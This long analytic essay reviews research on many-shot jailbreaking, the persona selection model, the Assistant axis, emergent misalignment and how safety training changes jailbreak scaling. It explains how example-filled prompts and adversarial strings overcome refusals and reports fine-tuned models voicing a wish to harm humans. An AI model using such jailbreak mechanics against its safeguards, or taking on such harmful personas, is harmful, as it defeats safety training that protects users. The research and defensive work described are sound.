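The idea is older than their paper. Jacob Andreas argued in 2022 that a model trained only to predict text can infer the beliefs and goals of whoever probably wrote it. In the same year, an essayist writing as janus compared the model to a simulator that can run many different characters. Murray Shanahan and colleagues applied this to chatbots in 2023, arguing that a chatbot's behavior is better described as role-play than in terms of human mental states. Marks and colleagues credit all three and don't claim the idea is new. They call their version the persona selection model, where "model" means a theory, not a neural network.

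The theory depends on separating the language model from the Assistant. The language model is the network that produces all the text, and the Assistant is a character in that text, as Hamlet is in a play. Marks and colleagues think it is reasonable to discuss the Assistant's goals and beliefs, as a reader might discuss Hamlet's, even if the network has none of its own.

In this theory, pre-training gives the model a probability distribution over characters, and post-training supplies evidence about which of them the Assistant is. Training on an answer shifts probability toward the characters who would have given it. The result is still a distribution, so a conversation can shift it further. Marks and colleagues explain many-shot jailbreaking as a shift of this kind, in which the examples are overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with every request.

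Under that explanation, the model still plays the Assistant but has changed its estimate of what the Assistant is like. The examples might instead lead it to play a different character, or no particular character. Post-trained models do sometimes stop answering as the Assistant. For example, when a user's message consisted only of a placeholder from a code template, Claude Opus 4.5 continued the program in which the placeholder would normally appear. A list of a hundred questions and answers is also a familiar kind of document, and a model could extend it without representing anyone as the speaker. The final answer would be the same in every case, so distinguishing these explanations requires other evidence.

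### What a character adds to a task

Xie and colleagues' latent concept can be any hidden property of a text. In the persona account, it is a set of traits that tend to occur together, so evidence of one trait should also shift others that don't appear in the examples.

The extroversion questionnaire can show by how much. As before, the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, and extroverts give outgoing answers 90% of the time while introverts give them 10% of the time. Suppose also that 70% of the extroverts and 30% of the introverts would try bungee jumping, which none of the examples mentions.

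| Outgoing answers in the prompt | Probability of another outgoing answer | Probability of "yes" to bungee jumping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 16% | 33% |
| 3 | 44% | 47% |
| 4 | 79% | 65% |
| 6 | 90% | 70% |

If the model had only inferred the rule "give the outgoing answer to questions about socializing", the last column would stay at 30%. If it had inferred a character, the column would rise, but it couldn't go above 70%, because some extroverts are afraid of heights. Traits outside the examples should therefore shift less than the trait in them, and the shift should be largest for traits that usually appear with that trait in the training text. These traits needn't go together in real people, since the text also contains stereotypes.

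### The Assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried to locate the Assistant among other characters in the activations of three models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, including consultant, gamer, oracle and ghost. For each role, they combined five instructions with 240 questions, which produced 1,200 answers. Different characters would answer the questions differently; one asked how they view people who take credit for others' work. Another language model judged whether each answer was in character, and the researchers averaged the middle-layer activations over the in-character answers.

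Lu and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors differ most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The roles' positions along it were similar across models, with correlations above 0.92. When the researchers placed the models' ordinary answers along this direction, the answers fell within 3% of the end with the evaluators and consultants. On the other leading directions, the ordinary answers lay much closer to the middle.

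The ordinary answers were not used to calculate the direction, so their position at the end of it is a real finding. But the calculation included answers in which the model played a role while still calling itself an AI, so the direction may partly measure how completely a model takes on a role, whichever role it is.

For their later experiments, the researchers defined the Assistant axis as the average activation for ordinary answers minus the average for fully played roles. They steered the models along it in both directions to test its effects. Models told to be a lawyer or an economist usually still call themselves AIs, but steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to drop that identity. When playing an economist, Qwen normally named Alibaba as its developer, but after steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

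Prompts that assigned a harmful character produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a character. Steering the models toward the Assistant reduced these rates significantly, and in most cases the models still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

The axis also seems to exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues extracted the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions. When the text began "My job is to", steering toward the Assistant produced more completions about supportive jobs, such as therapist and consultant. This fits the claim that post-training selects from characters the base model already has, though the axis later gains new associations, such as being an AI.

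#### Drift and its limits

A model can also move along the axis without anyone asking for a new character. Lu and colleagues had other AI systems play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four areas. The models stayed near the Assistant end while helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it when the simulated user discussed emotional problems or asked philosophical questions about AI.

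The content of the latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous answer. This is hard to reconcile with the view that many-shot jailbreaking is a slow drift along the axis. The model would refuse the last request in such a prompt if it were sent alone, so the earlier examples must make the difference. But the earlier answers in these conversations were the model's own, mostly in its usual character, so they gave it little reason to expect a different character to answer next.

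Distance from the Assistant also doesn't determine how a character behaves. In another experiment, models were assigned a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. Models farther from the Assistant in the first turn gave harmful answers more often in the second, but the correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounted for at most about a quarter of the variation. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

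Lu and colleagues limited the drift with a method they call activation capping, which sets a minimum for how Assistant-like the activations can be:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant axis and τ is the minimum allowed value along that axis. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If the activation measures 2 along the axis, the min term in the formula is −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the measurement to 5. An activation that measures 6 stays the same.

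Capping at several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful answers to the role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the layers and the threshold using these same tests, so the result may somewhat overstate how well capping works.

Applying capping to prompts full of examples could help explain many-shot jailbreaking. Capping should weaken the examples' effect if they work by moving the model away from the Assistant, but it might do little if they only change the model's estimate of what the Assistant is like. The capping test used prompts that openly assigned a role, so its results don't settle this.

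### Evidence from prompts

Marks and colleagues cite 2025 interpretability research by Chen and colleagues (a different Chen from the one behind the refusal defense in the previous section). That research found directions in the activations for traits such as sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement) and a tendency to make things up. Adding one of these directions gave the Assistant the trait. Examples of the trait in the prompt shifted the activations along the same direction, as did instructions and training data.

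This is the interpretability result closest to many-shot jailbreaking, but it only concerns how examples of a trait affect that same trait. A rule narrower than a change of persona could produce the same effect. The persona account makes the riskier prediction that unrelated traits will change too.

Berczi, Kim and colleagues tested this prediction in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, without changing any weights. They filled prompts with questions and answers that gave individually harmless biographical facts about a historical figure, Adolf Hitler in the main experiment, without naming him. Llama 3.3 70B began to identify as Hitler more than half the time after about six facts, and the increase with the number of facts fit Bigelow and colleagues' formula. Its answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, became worse at the same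 time. Their average score for how well they reflected good values fell from about 92 to about 53 out of 100.

None of the facts concerned politics or ethics, so a rule inferred from them alone couldn't explain the change. The result also varied widely. On a broader set of 38 questions, the average fell only from about 91 to 74, and GPT-4.1 was more resistant than Llama. Prompts about US presidents worked less well. After 32 examples, 40% to 60% of the answers reflected the president or his era.

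Putting up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or old-fashioned bird names in the prompt caused essentially no change of character, although fine-tuning on the same material had caused one in earlier research. Berczi and colleagues suggest that examples in a prompt must point to a coherent character who is well represented in the training text. A run of compliant answers could suggest a familiar type, such as an assistant without rules, though not a particular famous person. This experiment doesn't show whether such a type is coherent enough to change the model's character.

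Another, simpler explanation for the successes is that the model remains the helpful Assistant throughout, works out what the user wants, and plays the part. A reader who tried a version of the experiment found that Llama often remarked that the user seemed to be assembling somebody's profile. In reply, Berczi agreed that models recognize that the user wants them to adopt a character, and described the effect of the examples as "largely role-play".

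In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked for signs of this inside the model. They trained a simple classifier (a probe) to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations. They then had models play 15 historical characters. Charles Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether, which modern physics rejects. If a model adopted Darwin's beliefs, its activations should represent that statement as closer to true.

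Instructions and up to 32 biographical examples changed what the models said, but hardly changed what they represented as true. Even fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on a character's answers raised the score of the character's outdated beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. False claims that the character would have believed still scored higher than false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

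A novelist can write a convincing believer in a flat Earth without coming to doubt that it is round. Sturgeon and colleagues' result therefore fits the simulation view well and counts against the stronger idea that a prompt full of examples converts the model. But their longest prompts had 32 examples, so the result doesn't show what happens with hundreds.

The abstract of *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* also describes models adopting personas that are consistent with the behavior in their context, and attributes this to a drive for self-consistency. That wording suggests a motive, but a model that only inferred who was speaking would also behave consistently.

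*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts that simply describe a person. The researchers changed one of 57 attributes at a time, such as willingness to take risks, and measured how the log odds of an answer shifted. They compared base and post-trained versions of seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, treating post-training as multiplying each attribute's effect by some factor. In two of the models, using separate factors for different attributes and tasks predicted the answers to new questions significantly better than using the same factor throughout, though the improvement was modest.

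These factors didn't transfer well. When the researchers applied one model's factors to another and adjusted only their overall size, the predictions were worse than those from a single shared factor in 40 of 42 comparisons. Factors fitted to one wording of a prompt also became less accurate when the wording changed. The effects of an attribute usually kept their direction after post-training, as the persona account requires. But the account offers no way to predict the size of these effects, so a small or uneven shift in an unrelated trait would be hard to interpret as evidence for or against it.

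### Evidence from fine-tuning

Much of the best evidence that one trait brings others with it comes from fine-tuning. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that some then expressed a desire to harm humans, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* treats this as an instance of a general pattern in which narrow training changes behavior far outside its subject. Marks and colleagues describe another case, in which a model trained to use archaic bird names began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, and said there were 38 US states.

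The persona account explains both cases by what the training data suggest about the kind of person who would write them. Someone who inserts security flaws without being asked may be malicious, and someone who uses archaic bird names probably lives in the past. An experiment supports this explanation. When researchers kept the insecure code but changed the user's request to ask for it explicitly, the code no longer implied a bad character, and training on it no longer made the model broadly misaligned.

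Critics can object that persona explanations are too easy to produce after the fact. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not malicious ones, so if the trained models had stayed benign, the persona account could have explained that too. One answer is that the flaws in the training data were too blatant to look like ordinary carelessness. Another is that malice only has to become more likely than it was before training, even if carelessness remains more likely. Both answers are reasonable, but a surprising prediction that comes true supports a theory more than an explanation of results already known.

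*Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about human characters who help others. In 100 of the stories, the helper gives subtly harmful advice after someone insults them. The fine-tuned Assistant then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and never with a polite one, a result the persona account may not have predicted. Training only on harmless stories left the rate with rude users below 1%.

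A story about a person called Alex should be evidence about Alex, not about the Assistant. The researchers acknowledge that the Assistant picking up habits from such stories may conflict with the persona selection model. But they also found that it did so more often when the characters resembled it. The Assistant was more likely to copy helpful characters than dismissive ones, while a dismissive persona, set up by an instruction, was more likely to copy dismissive ones. Characters thus seem to share parts of their representation, which makes "selecting" one of them a loose description.

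Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far a trait spreads. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe answers about one subject, such as medicine, and compared how often the models gave unsafe answers on that subject and on others, such as home repairs. They converted each rate p with the probit function Φ⁻¹, which gives the number of standard deviations that corresponds to it on a bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, for example, and 84% becomes 1. The converted rates then fell close to a straight line:

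Φ⁻¹(p on the new subject) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(p on the trained subject)

The slope β measures how strongly changes on the trained subject carry over to the new one. With invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.8, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of the medical questions would give them to 31% of the home repair questions. If the medical rate were 84%, the home repair rate would be 62%.

For each pair of subjects, models of different families and sizes followed approximately the same line. A line fitted to four models predicted the fifth fairly well for unsafe answers, with a median R² of 0.67, and very well for sycophancy, with a median of 0.94. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for.) Models became about as sycophantic on new subjects as on the one they were trained on.

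The spread of unsafe answers also depended on which layers the researchers trained. For the spread from medicine to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. The persona account alone doesn't predict this difference, because the training examples were the same and implied the same things about the character.

Results from fine-tuning may not apply to prompts. Training a model on the bird names changed its apparent century, but putting them in the prompt as examples did not. Sturgeon and colleagues also found that emergent misalignment shifted a model's representation of truth much more than role-play did. On Llama 3.3 70B, false statements about historical atrocities rose by 0.28 on the same scale, although these statements differed from those used for the historical characters.

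Berczi and colleagues combined the two methods by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the biographical facts, then adding examples of a normal AI assistant's answers to the prompt. The examples reversed 68% of the decline in answer quality after two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five. This fits a Bayesian account in which training shifts the prior and the examples in the prompt then have to overcome it. It also suggests that prompts and fine-tuning act on something in common, even if fine-tuning has a deeper effect.

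### Whose trait is it?

A trait direction can be active because the model is playing a character with that trait, or only because the text is about such a character. In research on GPT-4o cited by Marks and colleagues, the feature that most strongly controlled emergent misalignment was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Similarly, a prompt with a hundred answers from an extrovert could activate an extroversion direction even if the model had no tendency to answer like an extrovert.

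*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) shows that a model can represent the personality of someone it is only reading about. The researchers built directions for 385 pairs of opposite traits from first-person answers, then applied them to quoted dialogue from 256 fictional characters. The quotations contained almost no words that named a trait, but the resulting profiles agreed moderately with people's ratings of the characters, with a median correlation of 0.33 over all the traits. The directions therefore track the quoted character's personality and not just vocabulary.

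An experimenter can separate the speaker from the content by keeping the text nearly the same and changing only the character. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had Gemma-3-27B choose between many pairs of tasks and found a direction in its activations that predicted which tasks it preferred. They also compared 500 harmful tasks with 500 harmless ones on the same topics, each with an answer already written.

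For the default Assistant, the harmless tasks scored higher along this direction, by 4.52 on average. With an instruction to be evil, the harmful tasks scored higher, by 1.15. As a check, the researchers made the same prediction with a separate network that only encodes the content of a text. The harmless tasks then scored higher in both cases, by 3.23 without the instruction and 1.01 with it.

This is good evidence that a direction can reflect the character being played and not just the topic. It isn't decisive, because the check also moved toward the harmful tasks, and a different instruction, to lie, completely reversed it on true and false statements. The experiment also used an explicit instruction rather than examples. A similar test with a hundred extrovert answers would show whether examples alone can change what the model represents as its own preferences.

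### How much does the account leave out?

In-context learning often works when no character is involved, as with the sums that were one too high and the swapped sentiment labels, which also followed Bigelow and colleagues' formula. A character with no traits apart from doing the task adds nothing to the explanation, so it wouldn't help a defender to reply that somebody must have swapped the labels. A smooth rise in compliance therefore can't show that the model has inferred a person. Evidence for that would have to come from the model showing traits that the examples don't demonstrate.

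Jailbreaks with meaningless text are a different problem. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used optimization to find strings of apparent nonsense that led models to comply with harmful requests. Such a string is hardly evidence that the Assistant is a compliant person. Marks and colleagues agree, and suggest that the string disrupts the simulation itself, much as drugging an author would disrupt the story. Once the answer begins with agreement, the model continues as an agreeing Assistant would.

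That explanation is plausible, since the procedure searched for strings that make the answer begin with agreement. But it protects the theory from a counterexample unless researchers have another way to tell a fault from a change of character. Many-shot prompts are easier for the persona account to explain, because their examples are in ordinary language and carry information about the speaker.

Refusals may not depend entirely on the Assistant either. Marks and colleagues report that post-trained models strongly resist continuing certain extremely harmful documents even when the text contains no conversation and no Assistant. Switching characters might therefore not be enough to remove a refusal. Researchers comparing models before and after post-training have also found a small number of new internal features, under 1% in one study, which often relate to refusal and other behaviors that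 post-training adds.

The Assistant's preferences can also affect what the model writes as other characters. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a task that Claude tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. It wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model usually gave each result a probability of about 50%. A network that only predicted what a user would write about a fair coin would not be expected to favor either side. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may influence everything the model writes, but they acknowledge that the network itself could have acquired similar preferences.

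It is unclear how much of a model's behavior the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the network is a neutral simulator and all goals belong to the characters it plays. At the other, the network has its own goals and hides them behind the Assistant. In between, the network might have a simple mechanism that switches between characters in ways that serve a goal none of them has. Gilg and colleagues looked for preferences that stay the same whichever character the model plays and found no clear sign of them, which is some evidence against hidden goals in the network. However, they tested only seven personas, all set up by instructions.

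Other researchers reject the idea that a model's sense of itself is a choice among fixed personalities. They point out that people also infer who they are from their past behavior, but can reflect on those conclusions and revise them. An AI system has even more room for revision, because it could identify with its weights, with a single conversation or with a character that several models share. If that is right, a list of personality traits may leave out what matters most about how a model treats the examples. The same hundred answers could affect a model differently depending on whether it regards them as its own record or as a text somebody gave it to continue.

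## How does safety training change the effect?

A many-shot prompt has to overcome whatever safety training did to the model, so comparing the curves before and after training is a way to study the mechanism. Training might lower the prior of a behavior, so the model rarely produces it without examples. It might also erase the knowledge needed to produce the behavior, or stop the model from learning it in context.

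The Bayesian law from Arora and colleagues has separate constants for the priors, for what the model knows about each task and for the weight of each example, so we can use it to compare these changes. The table applies the law to the extrovert questionnaire, starting from the same answer rates and prior odds of 1 to 1,000 as before, with each example counting for a tenth of its full weight. "Lower prior" reduces the odds to 1 to 1,000,000. "Lost knowledge" means the model expects extroverts to give the outgoing answer 30% of the time instead of 90%, and "slower learning" means each example counts for a fiftieth of its full weight instead of a tenth.

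| Examples | Before training | Lower prior | Lost knowledge | Slower learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 32 | 52% | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| 64 | 90% | 55% | 21% | 11% |
| 128 | 90% | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| 256 | 90% | 90% | 30% | 89% |

A test without examples gives 10% in every column, so it can't be used to distinguish these changes. With enough examples, a lower prior only delays the switch, whereas lost knowledge limits how high the probability can go. Slower learning makes the probability rise more gradually, and if the examples had no weight, it would stay at 10%. In the power law, a lower prior corresponds roughly to a higher intercept, lost knowledge to a higher floor, and slower learning to a flatter slope.

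### Training against misbehavior

Anil and colleagues measured the power law at several points during ordinary post-training. Insults became less likely without examples during both supervised learning and reinforcement learning, and so did deceptive answers during reinforcement learning, the only stage at which they measured them. On log-log axes the lines moved up but stayed about as steep. (One caption in the paper says that training lowered the intercept, but it refers to the probability of the behavior, which falls as the negative log-likelihood rises.)

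The invented case from the first section shows what a higher intercept achieves. With K = 0, the number of examples that brings the negative log-likelihood down to a level L is:

n = (C/L)^(1/α)

With C = 10 and α = 0.5, it took 256 examples to reach a negative log-likelihood of 0.625, a typical probability of 54%. If training doubles C to 20, the probability after one example falls from about 1 in 22,000 to about 1 in 500 million. But reaching 54% then takes only four times as many examples, 1,024. If training instead halved α and left C at 10, reaching 54% would take 65,536 examples.

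Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept might be enough protection for a product with a short context window. They argue that a defense for longer windows has to flatten the slope or raise the floor K, and they saw no significant change in K during either kind of training.

Ordinary post-training may contain few long runs of misbehavior, so the researchers also trained models specifically on prompts that contain them. In the supervised version, they trained a model to give harmless answers after up to ten examples of misbehavior, then tested it with up to 30. In the reinforcement learning version, they gave a smaller Claude 2.0 model similar prompts and penalized harmful answers. Both versions raised the intercept and left the exponent largely unaffected. Increasing the share of these prompts to as much as half of the reinforcement learning mix made no qualitative difference.

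After enough of the same supervised training, adding examples of harmless answers to the prompt no longer made a harmless answer more likely, and the slope approached zero. The model had apparently already learned to answer harmlessly. Examples of misbehavior still shifted its behavior about as quickly as before.

The reinforcement learning results are harder to interpret, because the harmless answers also became less likely during training. Anil and colleagues think the model's style had drifted away from the fixed texts they used for measurement. That drift would also make the harmful texts less likely, so some of the rise in the intercept may reflect a change of style rather than a stronger tendency to refuse. They also checked whether reinforcement learning had changed how concentrated the model's probabilities were, and concluded that this wasn't the main cause.

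### Prior or knowledge?

Arora and colleagues used small transformers to test whether training changes the prior or the knowledge. They took the networks they had trained on five artificial processes and fine-tuned them on text from only one. This fine-tuning was a simple stand-in for safety training, and the other four processes represented unwanted behavior. They then put examples from those four in the prompt to see whether the behavior came back.

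Light fine-tuning mainly changed the prior. After a certain amount of training, which was greater for larger networks, the prior shifted abruptly toward the favored process. Heavier fine-tuning also lowered the probabilities the networks gave to correct continuations of the other four processes, which suggests they had lost some of their knowledge of those processes.

The researchers also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. DPO changed more of the networks' knowledge, including knowledge of the process it was meant to favor. This can happen because DPO rewards the model for increasing the ratio of the preferred text's probability to the rejected text's, compared with the ratio before training. If the preferred text's probability falls from 40% to 20% and the rejected text's falls from 10% to 2%, the ratio rises from 4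 to 10 even though both texts have become less likely.

These conclusions depend on interpreting the constants of the Bayesian law as priors and knowledge, and the law fit less well after fine-tuning. Its typical error rose from about 3% of the average probability to 7% after supervised fine-tuning and 9% after DPO. The competing formulas did not fit meaningfully better, but the constants are less trustworthy when none of the formulas describes the curve well.

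To test a real model, Arora and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the Instruct version, which Meta had post-trained. They filled the context window with examples from two reasoning tests, three sets of personality questions and a set of forbidden requests based on HarmBench. According to the fitted law, the Instruct model had lower priors for the unwanted personality traits and for complying with the forbidden requests. With enough examples, the posterior for these behaviors still approached 100% in both versions. Arora and colleagues take this as evidence that post-training changes the prior but leaves the knowledge intact, perhaps because developers use so much less computing power for it than for pre-training.

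The result is less conclusive than it sounds. The law guarantees that the posterior will eventually saturate when the examples favor a behavior, so the informative finding is that it saturated within the model's context window. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, and Meta's post-training taught the Instruct version to follow instructions as well as to refuse. The Instruct model generally learned better from examples than the base model did, except on the forbidden requests. The lower prior might fully explain that exception, but safety training could also have made this behavior somewhat harder to learn or produce.

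### Fine-tuning that flattened the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery got a different result in 2025 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned on about 4,000 conversations. Some contained dozens of examples of an assistant insulting users or answering harmful questions, followed by a final answer in which the assistant behaved properly. In these conversations, they trained the model only on the final answer. Half of them used the model's standard role labels, and half used invented ones. The rest of the data was ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence tasks, included to preserve in-context learning.

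The invented labels relate to a second defense, input cleaning. The company running a model removes the official role labels from whatever a user submits, so a fabricated conversation no longer looks like a record of the model's own answers. The table shows the slope and intercept on cleaned prompts before and after fine-tuning. A negative slope means examples make the misbehavior more likely. The intercepts are logarithms of the negative log-likelihood per token, so a higher intercept means the misbehavior starts out less likely.

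| Test questions | Slope before | Slope after | Intercept before | Intercept after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, same source as the training data | −0.022 | −0.013 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Harmful questions, second source | −0.003 | 0.003 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Harmful questions, third source | −0.007 | 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Insults, same source as the training data | −0.013 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

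Fine-tuning flattened the slope significantly on all four sets and eliminated the downward trend on three, while the intercepts changed little. This is nearly the reverse of what Anil and colleagues found. Fine-tuning also flattened the slopes when the prompts kept the standard labels. On the insult set, with 48 examples and standard labels, AI judges found 3% to 4% of the original model's answers appropriate, and 97% to 100% of the fine-tuned model's.

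Input cleaning without fine-tuning also helped. It flattened the slope on the harmful questions, though not on the insults, and almost all of the answers to the harmful questions were appropriate.

The fine-tuned model was still capable of ordinary in-context learning. In one test, it had to work out from examples alone that it should label each digit in a string of ones and zeros as odd or even, and it did this as well as the original model with up to 64 examples. It also refused fewer harmless requests that looked harmful, and its score on a standard conversation test didn't change significantly. The main drawback was in long, friendly conversations, where AI judges comparing the two models' answers usually preferred the original's. These results count against the worry that a developer can't remove the vulnerability without damaging in-context learning, at least for a small model and one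 simple task.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the flatter slope to the invented labels in their training data. They report that without these labels, the fine-tuned model didn't generalize beyond its training set. The prompt lengths used in training and testing may matter as much. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained on as many as 49 harmful questions or 65 insults and tested on no more than 48. Their test never went beyond the lengths used in training, and the context window of 8,192 tokens left little room for longer prompts.

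On the harmful questions from the training source, the slope remained negative, so fine-tuning may only have delayed the effect. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the model would begin to comply with these questions once the prompt was about four times as long as its context window. If the effect did return at greater lengths, they think training on longer prompts might help. Only people who can change the model's weights can do such training, which is one reason Chen and colleagues proposed their appended refusal instead.

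### Current models

The models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since changed how they train for robustness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, describes the model as significantly harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer sequences of messages and actions. It attributes the improvement to new training techniques. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of jailbreaks that seek help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

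The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on its safety tests, describes how the company measured this robustness. OpenAI tested the model without the classifiers and other safeguards used in the finished product, so the results concern the model itself. Half of the fixed jailbreak prompts came from an attacking system that had supplied no training data. In another test, attacking systems conversed with the model and adapted to its answers. Astra did better than earlier models even though these attackers differed considerably from those used in training.

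This is good evidence that robustness can carry over to new attacks, but it doesn't give a slope or an intercept for many-shot prompts. The adaptive test plots success against the number of separate attacks, not the number of examples in a prompt. The model also writes its own replies in these conversations, so an early refusal can help it keep refusing, whereas the example replies in a many-shot prompt all comply.

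Other 2026 system cards have similar gaps. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 Thinking in long simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, which can reveal problems that a single exchange would miss. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn conversations, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Newer models are therefore not more robust on every measure. None of these results shows whether the slope that Anil and colleagues measured in 2024 has changed, and that year's compliance rates shouldn't be read as estimates for current models.

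### What the explanations make of the slope

The standard Bayesian reading of a higher intercept is a lower prior, but the two don't match exactly. As long as a behavior is very unlikely, lowering its prior adds a constant to its negative log-likelihood. In the invented case, going from one example to four lowers the negative log-likelihood from 10 to 5. If a lower prior added 10 to both values, the fall would be from 20 to 15, and the line would be much flatter, with an exponent of about 0.2 instead of 0.5. To keep the exponent at 0.5, the negative log-likelihood would have to fall from 20 to 10, so the same examples would need to have twice the effect on the log-likelihood.

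Anil and colleagues' data can't easily distinguish these possibilities. On deceptive requests, the plotted values run only from about 510 to 570, and over a range that narrow, adding a constant looks almost the same as multiplying by a constant. An unchanged slope is therefore consistent with training lowering the prior, but doesn't confirm it.

Bayesian inference can also explain the flat slopes after Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning. Their training data contained a kind of document that was probably rare before, in which an assistant misbehaves many times and then behaves properly. After fine-tuning, the model assigns a higher probability to such documents, so a run of bad answers could be followed by either another bad answer or a good one. If both kinds of document predict the examples equally well, even a thousand examples provide no evidence about which answer comes next. The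 odd-or-even task is unaffected because nothing in the training data indicated that its last answer would break the pattern.

The attention account predicts the unchanged slope more directly. In one of the simple mechanisms from Anil and colleagues' appendix, an attention head divides its attention between the marker at the start of the text and the examples. If training gave that marker four times as much weight, the model would need four times as many examples to move the same distance from its default. For long prompts, the remaining distance would be four times as large but would shrink at the same rate, so a log-log plot would show a higher intercept and the same slope. Nobody has checked whether safety training does this to real attention heads. The fine-tuned Llama model still learned the odd-or-even task, so it can't simply have lost the heads that carry a pattern forward, and their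 influence must depend on what the examples contain.

On the persona account, general safety training makes the Assistant less likely to be someone who would comply, and the examples are then evidence that it is such a person after all. Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning could have taught the model that misbehavior in a transcript reveals nothing about its own character. In a side experiment that fits this explanation, they also trained the model to predict the misbehaving assistant's answers, hoping it would learn to distinguish that assistant from itself. The slopes became remarkably flat, but the researchers abandoned the method because the model might have learned the bad behavior too.

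Their attempts to make the same distinction through activation steering failed. Directions related to recognizing the model's own text and to the user and assistant labels either had too little effect or also disrupted normal processing. They suspected that the model didn't know how to use such signals, so they fine-tuned it with the directions in place, but this never reliably beat fine-tuning alone. They also taught it tasks that depended on reading the directions, such as identifying the tokens that carried the assistant direction. It learned that task perfectly but didn't apply the skill to refusing. These results don't support the persona account, though the model may have failed to connect an artificial signal with its own character.

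A motive to conform makes a less definite prediction. Reinforcement learning penalized harmful answers to prompts with up to ten examples, so a model that went along with the examples to win approval had reason to stop. The slope should then have flattened, at least for short prompts. It didn't, which is slight evidence against such a motive. But a model might expect approval for consistency only in longer prompts, and training changes much more than the reward a model expects.

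### Learned or only outweighed?

An unchanged slope doesn't show that a model never acquired the value behind its refusals, because the slope can be the same whether the examples counteract a firm commitment or a shallow habit. Examples can override what a model knows without erasing it, as Halawi and colleagues' false labels did. Similarly, some of Asch's participants gave wrong answers about lines they had seen correctly.

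Some values, though, are supposed to be insensitive to precedent. Reading two hundred lies doesn't give an honest person a reason to tell another, and someone who became less honest with each page would seem to lack part of what we mean by honesty. In this stricter sense, Anil and colleagues' training failed to instill the value. Their supervised model had learned the desired answers so thoroughly that harmless examples had no further effect, but harmful examples still changed its behavior. It had learned how to behave by default without learning to keep behaving that way when the examples in its prompt showed otherwise.

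Ackerman and Panickssery's results suggest that a model can acquire this resistance too, at least over a few dozen examples. The resistance carried over to harmful questions from two sources they hadn't used in training, although these were still requests for the same general kind of behavior. Their model may have learned to recognize transcripts of an assistant breaking familiar rules rather than to keep its character in general. The personality questionnaires could help distinguish these possibilities. If a long run of narcissistic answers still shifted the fine-tuned model as quickly as the original, its resistance would be specific to the misbehavior it was trained to resist.

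## Do language models conform to groups, and for what reason?

A motive to conform should be easiest to find when a model has a group to conform to. Since 2024, researchers have tested language models with versions of Asch's experiment, in which several other participants give the same wrong answer before the model's turn. The other participants are usually just text that the experimenters wrote, so every model faces the same group.

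### Asch's experiment with models

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built the BenchForm benchmark from 3,299 multiple-choice questions about logic and language. They tested 11 models, each alongside six scripted participants. On questions a model had answered correctly alone, they measured how often it answered incorrectly after all six participants chose the same wrong answer. The rate was 10% for Llama 3.1 405B, 15% for Llama 3 70B, 24% for GPT-4o, 29% for Qwen2 72B, 40% for Gemma 2 27B and 95% for Qwen2 7B, a much smaller model.

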